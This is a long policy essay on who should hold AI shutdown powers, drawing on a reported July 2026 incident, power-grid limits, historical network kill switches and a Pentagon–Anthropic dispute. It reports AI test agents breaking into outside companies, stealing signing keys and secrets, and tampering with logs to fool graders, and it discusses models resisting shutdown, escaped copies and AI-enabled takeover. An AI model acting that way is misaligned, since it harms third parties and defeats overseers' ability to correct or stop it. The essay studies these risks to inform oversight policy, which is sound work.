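Once OpenAI knew what had happened, this was the easiest kind of system to stop, because the models directing the agents ran on OpenAI's own servers, even though the agents had reached other companies' machines. OpenAI still took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, it found and stopped another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that had been getting little traffic. A regulator who relied on the company's confirmation would have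 believed for six days that the shutdown was complete.

An order also has to identify the right system. OpenAI stopped both the research model and models derived from it, which an order naming only the research model might have missed. An order to shut down "GPT-5.6 Sol" everywhere would have been too broad. The agents in the test ran without the safeguards on the version OpenAI gives customers, so the order would have cut off many people using a safer version.

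When a developer licenses its weights to a customer, the model may run in the customer's data centre, and the customer may not be prepared to stop it. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, but its respondents should know whether their employers have tested a shutdown.

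If a developer has published a model's weights openly, a government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop serving the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. This continued access can help defenders. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model, which no American shutdown order could have taken away during the attack.

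AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* describes a November 2026 FBI alert about hackers using ARTEX, an openly available AI program that automates computer break-ins. If an attacker connects such a program to a commercial model, the model's operator can block the account. If the program uses downloaded weights, officials have to find the attacker or the attacker's computer to stop it.

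Escaped copies are even harder to reach with a shutdown order, because there may be no attacker to look for. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where a copy could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's November recommendations concede that models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. The recommendations also call for regular independent tests of whether a model can resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

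### Cutting the power

If nobody can stop a system through its software, officials might try cutting off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues place this last among six increasingly drastic responses because it is the least precise and the most expensive. It becomes relevant when the developer cannot or will not act, when the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or when people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. These failures could easily happen together, since a capable system might cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown.

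The Brown paper considers an emergency small enough that the law would still matter, since officials might ignore legal obstacles in a catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space for their computing. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates credentials for itself under the firm's account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also takes payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

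Cutting the power could help here because investigators could identify the hardware the agent runs on. But Colgan and colleagues find five ways an order might fail, including difficulty locating the hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

If a utility disconnected a data centre, the computers inside would probably keep running, because many data centres switch to their own backup power automatically when they detect trouble on the grid. Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that about 70 data centres in Virginia did this when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did so in February 2025. After another line fault there in July 2026, demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost at once, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

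Backup generators might keep a data center running for a long time after it is disconnected from the grid. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the government asked East Coast sites to use their generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, describes on-site generation changing from a backup into a permanent supply at some new sites, which would make disconnection from the grid even less effective as a way to shut them down. Most generators eventually need more fuel, but waiting for them to run out would be too slow in an emergency.

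Disconnecting many sites at once could also damage the grid, because power stations would suddenly be producing more electricity than customers were using. In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued a "level three" warning about data centres. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that they are now large and unpredictable enough to cause problems that grow into widespread blackouts. The Virginia events of 2024 and 2025 each removed less than 2 gigawatts of demand, and the grid operator coped. Disconnecting one building would usually remove much less, but disconnecting a whole district of data centres might also cut off hospitals.

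The first difficulty, however, is legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for the sudden, urgent disconnection of an industrial site. The people who wrote those rules didn't imagine that something happening autonomously in a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order requiring the data centre's operator to shut down the machines. This should work better than an order to the utility, because people inside the building can also turn off the generators. But a court order takes time, and the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the judge signs it. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than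 people can detect it and issue an order.

The paper also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act does require companies to have a means of shutdown, but the criticism is fair in the paper's own scenario. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little for the act to cover it. The act may cover the developer, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent. The data centre's operator controls the building but only rents out space, and the act probably does not cover it either. If the Secretary of Homeland Security declared an emergency, there might be nobody who was both bound by a shutdown order and able to carry it out.

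California's recommendations give more attention to execution and would require companies to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that an order would take effect immediately, before a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. To help in the Brown scenario, the law would also have to bind colocation companies, which may know very little about what their tenants are running.

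### When copies have spread around the world

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought that shutting down a single building could be trivially easy, has also studied how to counter a rogue AI that has spread across the globe. In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer makes a preliminary assessment of three options: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

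A nuclear electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics that hospitals and power stations need, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. A global internet shutdown would need the cooperation of network operators in countries that distrust each other, and each copy of the AI would keep running on its own machine. Specialised AI tools would have to operate across the same networks as their target, and someone would need a way to stop them too.

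These options are so bad that it makes sense to focus on stopping a system while it still runs on hardware that somebody controls. Even then, faster switches may not help much if people recognise the danger late. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests they may be "a minor palliative" for the risk that an AI system's abilities grow very rapidly.

### Systems that work against a shutdown

An AI system may also try to prevent its own shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* says that models have already been caught trying. Much of the evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to provoke this behaviour, so it shows more about what models can do than about how often they would do it in ordinary use.

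The July agents seem to have been trying to pass their test, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to avoid being switched off. They tampered with logs to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. None of the tampering OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors use.

Still, what the agents stole could have helped a system avoid shutdown. On 13 July, agents took the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens and gave themselves administrator rights. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the stolen material where the earlier agents had left it and regained those rights. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store that day, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

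Artifactory's signing key served much the same purpose as a key for signing run permits. If agents stole a permit key in the same way, they could authorise themselves to keep running. An operator should therefore keep permit keys where no AI job can reach them, which is another reason to use hardware security modules. After a shutdown, the operator should also replace every credential the agents could have seen, so that another model can't use them to continue what the agents were doing.

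### A time budget for one hosted model

The July timings allow an estimate of where government authority would save time and where it would add time. The table covers a research model running on its operator's own servers. The new targets come from OpenAI's report, except for the 35 seconds the company claims for Control Room.

| Step | July 2026 | OpenAI's new target | Effect of government authority |
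|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the behaviour | Almost 8 days from the first command on a Hugging Face server to the alert | None | Shorter, if an agency collects reports from victims |
| Notify staff, decide and begin stopping | 5 hours 34 minutes | About an hour: 30 minutes to notify, 30 minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop | Shorter if the operator is reluctant, longer if officials must consent first |
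| Connect the behaviour with harm elsewhere | 4 days from Hugging Face's disclosure | None | Shorter, if an agency can compare both companies' records |
| Find and stop every copy | 10 days from the first stops | None | Shorter, if the law requires an up-to-date list of running copies |
| Verify the stop | OpenAI found another copy 6 days after reporting the family shut down | None | Longer if an inspector must confirm it, but more reliable |

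The steps overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their times. An inspector's visit does less harm than a delay before the stop, because most or all of the system is already off by then. The visit mainly delays the restart.

OpenAI received the crucial alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. If staff had met the new targets, the tests would have stopped by about 13:04. That would have prevented the theft of the 956 secrets, which the agents read at about 14:43. If staff had also needed an official's consent and waited two hours for it, the tests would have stopped at about 15:04, after the theft. In reality, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned problem.

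This comparison favors the new targets, because the alert was about unusual account activity that OpenAI only later connected with the cyber test, and staff can't stop the right job until they have identified it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be a great improvement, but OpenAI made this assessment after learning what to look for.

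A five-hour approval process would have added only about 1% to the 18 days between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the discovery of the last copy. If staff can stop a model within an hour of an alert, the same process makes the response six times as long. The agents needed less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers, so a five-hour delay could matter a great deal. Requiring government consent therefore slows the response proportionally more as monitoring improves. The one-of-two rule avoids that delay and still lets officials act when the operator hesitates, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

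Deadlines for reporting incidents are too long to help with an attack this fast. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a proposal to require reports to the department within seven days, with a further 48-hour limit for telling Congress about the most serious incidents. Seven days after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI had only just discovered its part in it. Such reports could help officials prevent later incidents, but officials would need alerts within minutes or hours to intervene during an attack.

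OpenAI may eventually remove people from the most urgent shutdown decisions. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and the company is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. Officials could not approve each automatic shutdown beforehand, but they could approve the rules that trigger it, as they do for automatic systems on rockets.

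## Whether government should be able to overrule the operator

Legislators disagree about whether officials should be able to order a stop that the operator doesn't want. This power differs from requiring an official's consent, which slows down an operator that already wants to stop. Senator Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, partly because he considered his idea the only workable one in the near term (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Representative Lieu wants the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to overrule the company. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends.

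The argument for Lieu's side has five premises:

1. Some failures would harm people far beyond the operator's customers.
2. An operator that would lose revenue, or lose ground to rivals, may stop too late.
3. The government may have intelligence that the operator lacks.
4. A decision of this scale needs public accountability.
5. Officials would decide well enough and fast enough to improve the outcome.

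The public has a stake in the decision because outsiders could be harmed. An operator might decide wrongly because it is under commercial pressure or because it lacks relevant intelligence, and the argument needs only one of these to be true. Accountability is about who has the right to decide, even when the operator would decide correctly. But if officials would make matters worse, they shouldn't have the power, even if the other premises are true.

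### Harm beyond the customers

Lieu says the bill would prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). AI agents have already broken into organisations that never chose to use them, though the harm was much less serious. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four online services during the July attack. Anthropic found that its models had entered three outside companies without permission during tests.

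Adam Thierer doubts that such breaches justify a mandatory switch. In Reason, he describes the July attack as a system doing what people had directed it to do. But OpenAI told its agents to attack software in a test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. A better objection to a mandatory switch is that companies have a reason to prevent harm to outsiders because courts can make them pay for it. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents.

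Lawsuits work less well for very large disasters. Shareholders in a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, even if an accident does ten times that much damage. Some heads of AI companies take outcomes on this scale seriously. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His figure is a guess about AI as a whole, and a kill switch could prevent only some of those outcomes. But the premise is only that some failures would do harm far beyond the customers, and the July attack was a small example.

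A mistaken shutdown can also hurt outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that relies on the model. Outages in November disrupted email, air travel and banking, which shows how many people an interruption can affect. They are poor evidence of a rogue AI, since Giella reports that the Trump administration says they were unconnected.

### Commercial pressure and voluntary pauses

In a statement, California Governor Newsom compares leaving regulation to AI companies with "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Mike Litvinenko, who runs Eximion, makes a similar point in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* He would let companies keep their own emergency stop but give a public body the formal authority, because the market rewards companies for releasing new capabilities faster than their competitors.

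An operator's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose an operator suspects that one of its models is dangerous. Stopping the model for a week would cost the operator $1 billion and its customers another $1 billion. Leaving it on creates a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage, of which courts would make the operator pay $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so stopping is worth the $2 billion it costs. But the operator's expected liability is only $0.5 billion, half of what it would lose by stopping, so if it cared only about money, it would keep the model running.

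Real companies also care about other things, and they sometimes stop voluntarily. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down all work on the research model and its relatives without being ordered to. In September it paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. This is good reason to doubt that an operator would always put speed first. However, withdrawing a model that customers are paying for cuts revenue the same day, whereas a pause in training delays a future product.

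Anthropic faced that harder choice in June, when officials asked it to withdraw two models it had just released, and it kept them running until the written order arrived. The jailbreak had appeared minor in its own tests, so it may have refused because it honestly disagreed. An outsider can't easily tell this from commercial pressure, and the company's own managers may not be able to either. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its cyber test continue after an alert looks more like a mistake, since no customer was paying for that test. Operators can therefore stop too late even when little revenue is at risk.

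Many people inside the industry seem to want outside help. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Their request was about the speed of development, not emergency shutdowns, but fear of rivals affects both. A company that shuts down its system alone may lose customers for good. If officials ordered every company with the same dangerous flaw to shut down, none would lose customers to the others, but an order to only one company wouldn't protect it in this way.

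### Who knows more

A shutdown order lets officials act on information they can't share with the operator. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign group plans to use a particular model in an attack, while the operator would see only an ordinary-looking account. The government could warn the operator without having any power to overrule it, but a full warning might expose a spy or a method of surveillance, and a vague one might not persuade the company to shut the model down and lose a week's revenue.

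The power to overrule the operator also lets officials act on information that nobody outside government can check. Anthropic says the White House never told it about the suspected Chinese use of the Fable jailbreak. If the suspicion was sound, the company had to judge the request without knowing one of the best reasons for it. An order would also have kept outsiders from learning that the suspicion was baseless, if it was. Having a judge examine the secret evidence in private soon after the order would reduce this problem without delaying officials.

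The government can also know much less than the operator. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Snow spoke for one state office, and federal agencies may have known more. But ControlAI, which supports government kill switches, says that governments have no infrastructure for detecting or responding to AI emergencies.

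Once an incident begins, the operator usually understands the system better than officials do. Its engineers know what normal behaviour looks like, which jobs share a credential, and which partial shutdown might avoid disconnecting a hospital. Officials should therefore have to consult the operator whenever there is time. But they should be able to act without its agreement, because OpenAI's staff had all this knowledge in June and still let the test go on.

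### Accountability to the public

When a chief executive decides to keep a suspect model running, people who never voted for that executive bear part of the risk. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half of those polled said that development should pause. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, and worry about AI doesn't settle who should control a kill switch.

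Giving the decision to an official doesn't by itself make it accountable. The June letter was a single page, issued without a prior hearing or published rule, as *The Captured Exception* on the blog harmoniousdiscourse complains. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Although voters can eventually remove a president, they can hardly use an election to reverse one shutdown.

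Better procedure answers much of this objection. California's November recommendations, as UA.News describes them, would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the system, before officials issue an order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its guidance. Anthropic also asked in June for a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

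A legislature could also make operators accountable without giving officials an emergency power. It could write the criteria for a shutdown into law, leave each company to apply them, and punish any company that ignored them. This would suit senators who agree with Kennedy that companies should keep the decision. It would do little for people harmed because a company misjudged the criteria, since any punishment would come after the harm.

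### Whether officials would improve the outcome

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, since it ended before even OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The June order shows that officials can act within hours once they know which model they want to stop. State authority is therefore better suited to a danger that lasts for days, such as a released model with broken safeguards, than to a brief intrusion.

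A fast decision helps only if it is right. The June order is the clearest example of officials using such a power, but it gives little evidence that they use it well, because the government has never published the analysis behind it. Officials, like operators, also have bad incentives. In the invented example, if the chance of a disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected damage falls to $0.5 billion, and a stop that costs $2 billion is a mistake. But an official might order the stop anyway, because they would pay none of that cost and would be blamed for a disaster.

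In TechRound, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs concludes that AI companies are the best place to regulate AI. He argues that a government could not catch individual criminals using AI without watching everyone's use of it. That is a serious objection to policing users, but a much weaker one to stopping a whole model, because stopping a model requires evidence about the model.

The best reply to doubts about officials is that they only need to improve on what the operator would do alone. If the operator can always stop its system without permission, officials' power to order a shutdown matters only when the operator hasn't stopped it. According to Al Bayan, California's plan follows this logic by giving the developer first responsibility for containing a failure.

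Sometimes an operator that declines to stop will be right. Officials need engineers who can examine the model to recognise those cases, which is why Litvinenko wants the public body to have technical capacity as well as court oversight. This is currently the weakest of the five premises, but it is also the one legislators can do most to make true, by paying for staff and giving them access to the models.

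### A false baseline of safety

Thierer also objects to the duty to have a switch. He warns in Reason that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" that everyone tries to meet. Companies would satisfy the government and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". He calls the result "a sort of false baseline of safety".

The federal bill is open to this criticism because it sets no maximum time for a switch to take effect. A company whose switch took a day could argue that it had complied, and its managers might see no reason to pay for a faster one. OpenAI built its 35-second switch although no law required it.

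Competition on safety works only if customers can tell a good kill switch from a bad one. For the 35-second figure, customers have to rely on OpenAI's own claim. Many businesses that use AI haven't voluntarily met even a low standard, since most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an agent. A law that required independent timed tests, and shortened the time limit as technology improved, would give companies more to compete on.

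The Reason article compares the bill with American drone rules, which it says required years of approvals and paperwork while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is weak because the July draft doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. Thierer is right that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so an order could take an American model offline while a Chinese competitor kept running. That drawback is a good reason to use the power rarely.

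The false baseline is just as much a problem for Kennedy's bill, which only requires a switch, so it isn't an argument against letting officials order a shutdown. A legislature could follow Thierer's advice and require no particular switch, but still let officials order a company to stop a dangerous model by whatever means the company has.

### Who triggers it, what stops, and when

Klaassen and Frazier consider it "dangerously unclear" who lawmakers want to activate a kill switch, what they want it to shut off and when they think using it is justified.

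An operator's conflict of interest is a reason to involve someone else, but it doesn't determine who that should be. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, an executive at the retailer EZContacts, argues in TechRound that neither companies nor individual governments should have the power, and proposes an international authority created for the purpose. ControlAI also raises the idea of an international kill switch. An international body might have less reason to favour one country's companies, but governments would first have to create it and agree to obey it, so a national agency with court review could start work much sooner.

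It is hard to decide what government may stop without also deciding when it may stop it. A mistaken order to suspend one account does little damage, so reasonable suspicion might be enough. Withdrawing a model from everyone could interrupt hospital care, so California's standard of compelling evidence fits that better. Requiring compelling evidence for every measure might force officials to let a suspect account do damage until they had it. Ryoji Morii, the founder of the company Insynergy, says in TechRound that somebody must be able to recognise in real time that a model has crossed the line, and must leave a clear record of why they stopped it.

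An operator needs less evidence to stop its own model than an official needs to order it stopped. The operator bears much of the loss from a mistaken shutdown and can restart the model when it likes, so the law should let it act on a hunch.

### What a key would add

Each premise, taken alone, supports something short of a state-held key.

| Premise | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Some failures harm outsiders | Liability for damage, and a duty to be able to stop the system |
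| Operators may stop too late | An outside body that can order a stop |
| The government may know more | A duty to share warnings, and an order when the reason must stay secret |
| The public needs accountability | Published criteria, court review and an investigation after each order |
| Officials would improve the outcome | Giving the order power to officials |

The first four premises can justify giving government the authority to order a shutdown, if officials are competent to use it. Letting government hold a key requires a further premise, that the operator would refuse an order or be unable to carry it out. ControlAI favors government switches because they would be fast, but a regulator can send orders to several companies at once, and a willing operator with a good switch can act within minutes. A key would save those minutes but wouldn't shorten the time officials spend deciding.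 The case for government custody therefore depends mainly on operators that won't or can't obey. Three hypothetical cases show the limits of that argument.

Suppose a company's chief executive believes a shutdown order is a political attack and refuses to obey it. The government asks a court for an injunction, and the model runs for another day. A state-held key might have stopped the model at once, but only if the company's servers still accepted the key, and executives ready to defy the government could have had engineers remove it before they announced their refusal. To be reliable, the key would have to work on something outside the company's control, such as chips that need a licence, which are still only proposals. If the company rents its servers, officials could order the cloud provider to cut off service without a key. A key would therefore be most useful against a company that owns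 its data centres. It would also prevent the company from holding out until a court had ruled, which matters if the order is unlawful.

Now suppose the executives would obey, but a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of the engineers who carry out shutdowns. The engineers withdraw the model from the public, report success and leave one copy running for the foreign service. They also learn from the order that somebody is suspicious. Officials with a key could have acted without telling anyone at the company. But engineers who control the servers could stop the key from working on the hidden copy, just as the defiant executives could. A confidential order to the cloud provider, followed by an outside inspection of its server records, would be more likely to find that copy. If the foreign service has people at the cloud provider too, the key would be useful only where none of them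 could tamper with the machine that checks it. The foreign service would also have a strong reason to steal the government's key.

An AI system might also lock the staff out. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers while it attacks air traffic control. This scenario is a fair test of who should hold a spare credential, though the article dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that makes bad policy. A shutdown order would achieve nothing here, because the company already wants to stop the system. A credential stored outside the company's network could work, provided the AI hasn't cancelled it along with the passwords. The holder wouldn't have to be a government, since a cloud provider or a security firm on contract could keep the credential and might respond faster.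 People at the data centre could also cut the power, if they knew which machines to switch off.

Letting government overrule the operator is easiest to defend when the government is the customer. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that, for AI that military missions depend on, the government must keep the contractual and technical authority to stop the system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one. It argues that the government must also be able to continue essential operations if its relationship with the supplier fails. A supplier might well refuse to help in such a dispute. A key that worked only on the military's copies would let officers stop them without interrupting anyone else's service. To keep those copies running after a break with the supplier, the military would also need the model weights and its own hardware.

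## Shutdown power as leverage between state and company

Anyone who can switch off a system that others depend on can ask for something in return for leaving it on. If the other side gives in, the system keeps running, and there may be no record of a threat. A government could therefore gain a great deal from a shutdown power without ever ordering a shutdown.

The threat of a shutdown gives an official more leverage over an operator when the shutdown would be expensive and seems likely. Suppose a model earns its operator $50 million a day, and the operator expects an unjustified order to last 18 days. The order would cost $900 million. If refusing an official's request raises the chance of such an order by 10 percentage points, refusing costs $90 million on average, and an operator that cared only about money would agree to any request that cost less. If the operator expected a court to lift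 the order after three days, refusing would cost only $15 million on average.

Likewise, a company that can switch off an army's AI system has leverage for as long as the army would need to install a replacement.

### How officials could misuse the power

An official could threaten a shutdown to punish a critic, help a competitor or extract a concession. Punishment is the easiest of these motives to spot, because it deters other critics only if they hear about it.

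An official can help one company by shutting down a competitor's model over a flaw that both companies' models share, and the shutdown can look like ordinary enforcement. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online although Anthropic's tests suggested that it could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Nobody has produced evidence that the government meant to help OpenAI, but an official who wanted to could have acted the same way.

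Concessions are the hardest to judge, because a condition for restarting a model may be a sensible safety measure. Anthropic's promise in June to cooperate with the government on future models may have been such a measure. But a company whose main product is offline will probably accept conditions it would otherwise fight, including some unrelated to safety, such as a cheaper government contract.

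### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress had a similar argument in 2010. That June, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and a new federal centre then impose emergency measures on companies that ran critical networks. Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". Lieberman made the label harder to dispute when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do the same.

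The sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress widened after the attack on Pearl Harbor, lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Under the new bill, by contrast, emergency measures would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them, and officials were supposed to choose the least disruptive measures that would work.

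A Senate committee approved the bill, which would have created a new power with limits, but the full Senate never voted on it. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, showing Americans how such a power might be used. The sponsors tried again the following month with a clause saying that no federal official could shut down the internet, but that version didn't pass either. Rand Paul, who blocked Senator Kennedy's AI bill in 2026, supported a 2020 attempt to curb the old wartime power. That attempt also failed, and Congress left the old power in place with very few limits.

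### A secret procedure for cutting mobile networks

Meanwhile, officials and phone companies had agreed on a way to shut down mobile networks without a vote in Congress. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in tunnels into New York, fearing that somebody might use a phone to set off a bomb. The federal government then adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303, which lets state or federal security officials request a shutdown in one tunnel or across a whole city. A federal coordinating centre asks them a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then passes the request to the phone companies, which carry it out. The centre also handles the return of service.

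The public doesn't know what the questions are. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested the document in 2012, and the following year a federal judge ordered the government to release it. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. It held that the government could withhold a record if releasing it might endanger lives, and did not have to identify whose lives were at risk. It also told the judge to check whether any part was safe to publish. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The case concerned only access to the document, so it did not settle when officials may lawfully cut off a network.

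Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a criminal who knew exactly how the centre authenticates a request could forge one. But the government could keep those details secret and still publish the conditions for a shutdown. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether a particular shutdown met those conditions.

In the clearest American case of political misuse of shutdown power, BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, cut mobile service in some of its stations in August 2011 to hinder a protest over a police shooting. BART controlled the equipment in those stations, so it did not have to persuade a phone company or a judge. California responded in 2013 with a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before they cut off communications. In an extreme emergency they may act first, but must apply to a court within hours.

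### Could a shutdown key help a small group seize power?

A more extreme fear is that control of advanced AI could let a few people take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, who can defeat the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, the leaders would need far fewer people. They might use systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers have missed, or powerful systems that nobody else can use.

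A stop key would give such a group little of this, because its holder can't use it to make a model obey new orders or to copy the weights. But the group could use it to take AI away from its opponents. If a president's staff could stop every commercial model and leave the army's running, journalists, courts and opposition parties would lose their AI tools while the government kept its own. The staff could also threaten an operator with a shutdown unless it gave them unrestricted access to its best model.

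Keys that sign run permits carry more of this risk because their holder decides who may use advanced AI. The holder could let an opponent's permits lapse and blame a technical problem.

A shutdown key could also make a takeover harder. A court that could stop military AI might interrupt a coup that depended on it, unless the plotters had already disabled the court's key. Company executives could also attempt a takeover, since they already control the most capable models, and a state that can stop those models has some protection against such an attempt. The effect of a key depends heavily on whose systems it can stop. The most dangerous key would be one held by the head of government that could stop everyone's AI except the government's.

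### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, alleged that Anthropic could switch off the military's AI. The department depended heavily on the company. Anthropic said in its court complaint that its model Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute between the department and Anthropic in detail. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said publicly that models at the time were not reliable enough to power weapons that choose and attack targets without human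 involvement.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats gave Anthropic a reason to sign, although they were inconsistent in implying that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

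Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, although the company would keep supplying the department for up to six months. The exception suggests that the military thought it might need that long to replace Claude.

The government had used its power as a customer, and every commercial model stayed online. But the threatened damage was comparable to that of a long shutdown. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. Trade associations told the court that member companies with no part in the dispute feared similar treatment.

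### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March to justify the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also called Claude a black box that might contain hidden backdoors. The department repeated the warning in a March court filing, saying that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

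Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In statements to the California court, its executives said that Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its contractor, and from then on cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. They added that the model does not change by itself, and that an improved version is a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it.

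These statements came from people with an obvious interest in the outcome. The department runs the systems and was well placed to contradict the statements, but it offered no evidence against them. On 17 March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or even shut off Claude. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

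Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. This is more serious than the first concern because tests can miss hidden behaviour. But it applies to any supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

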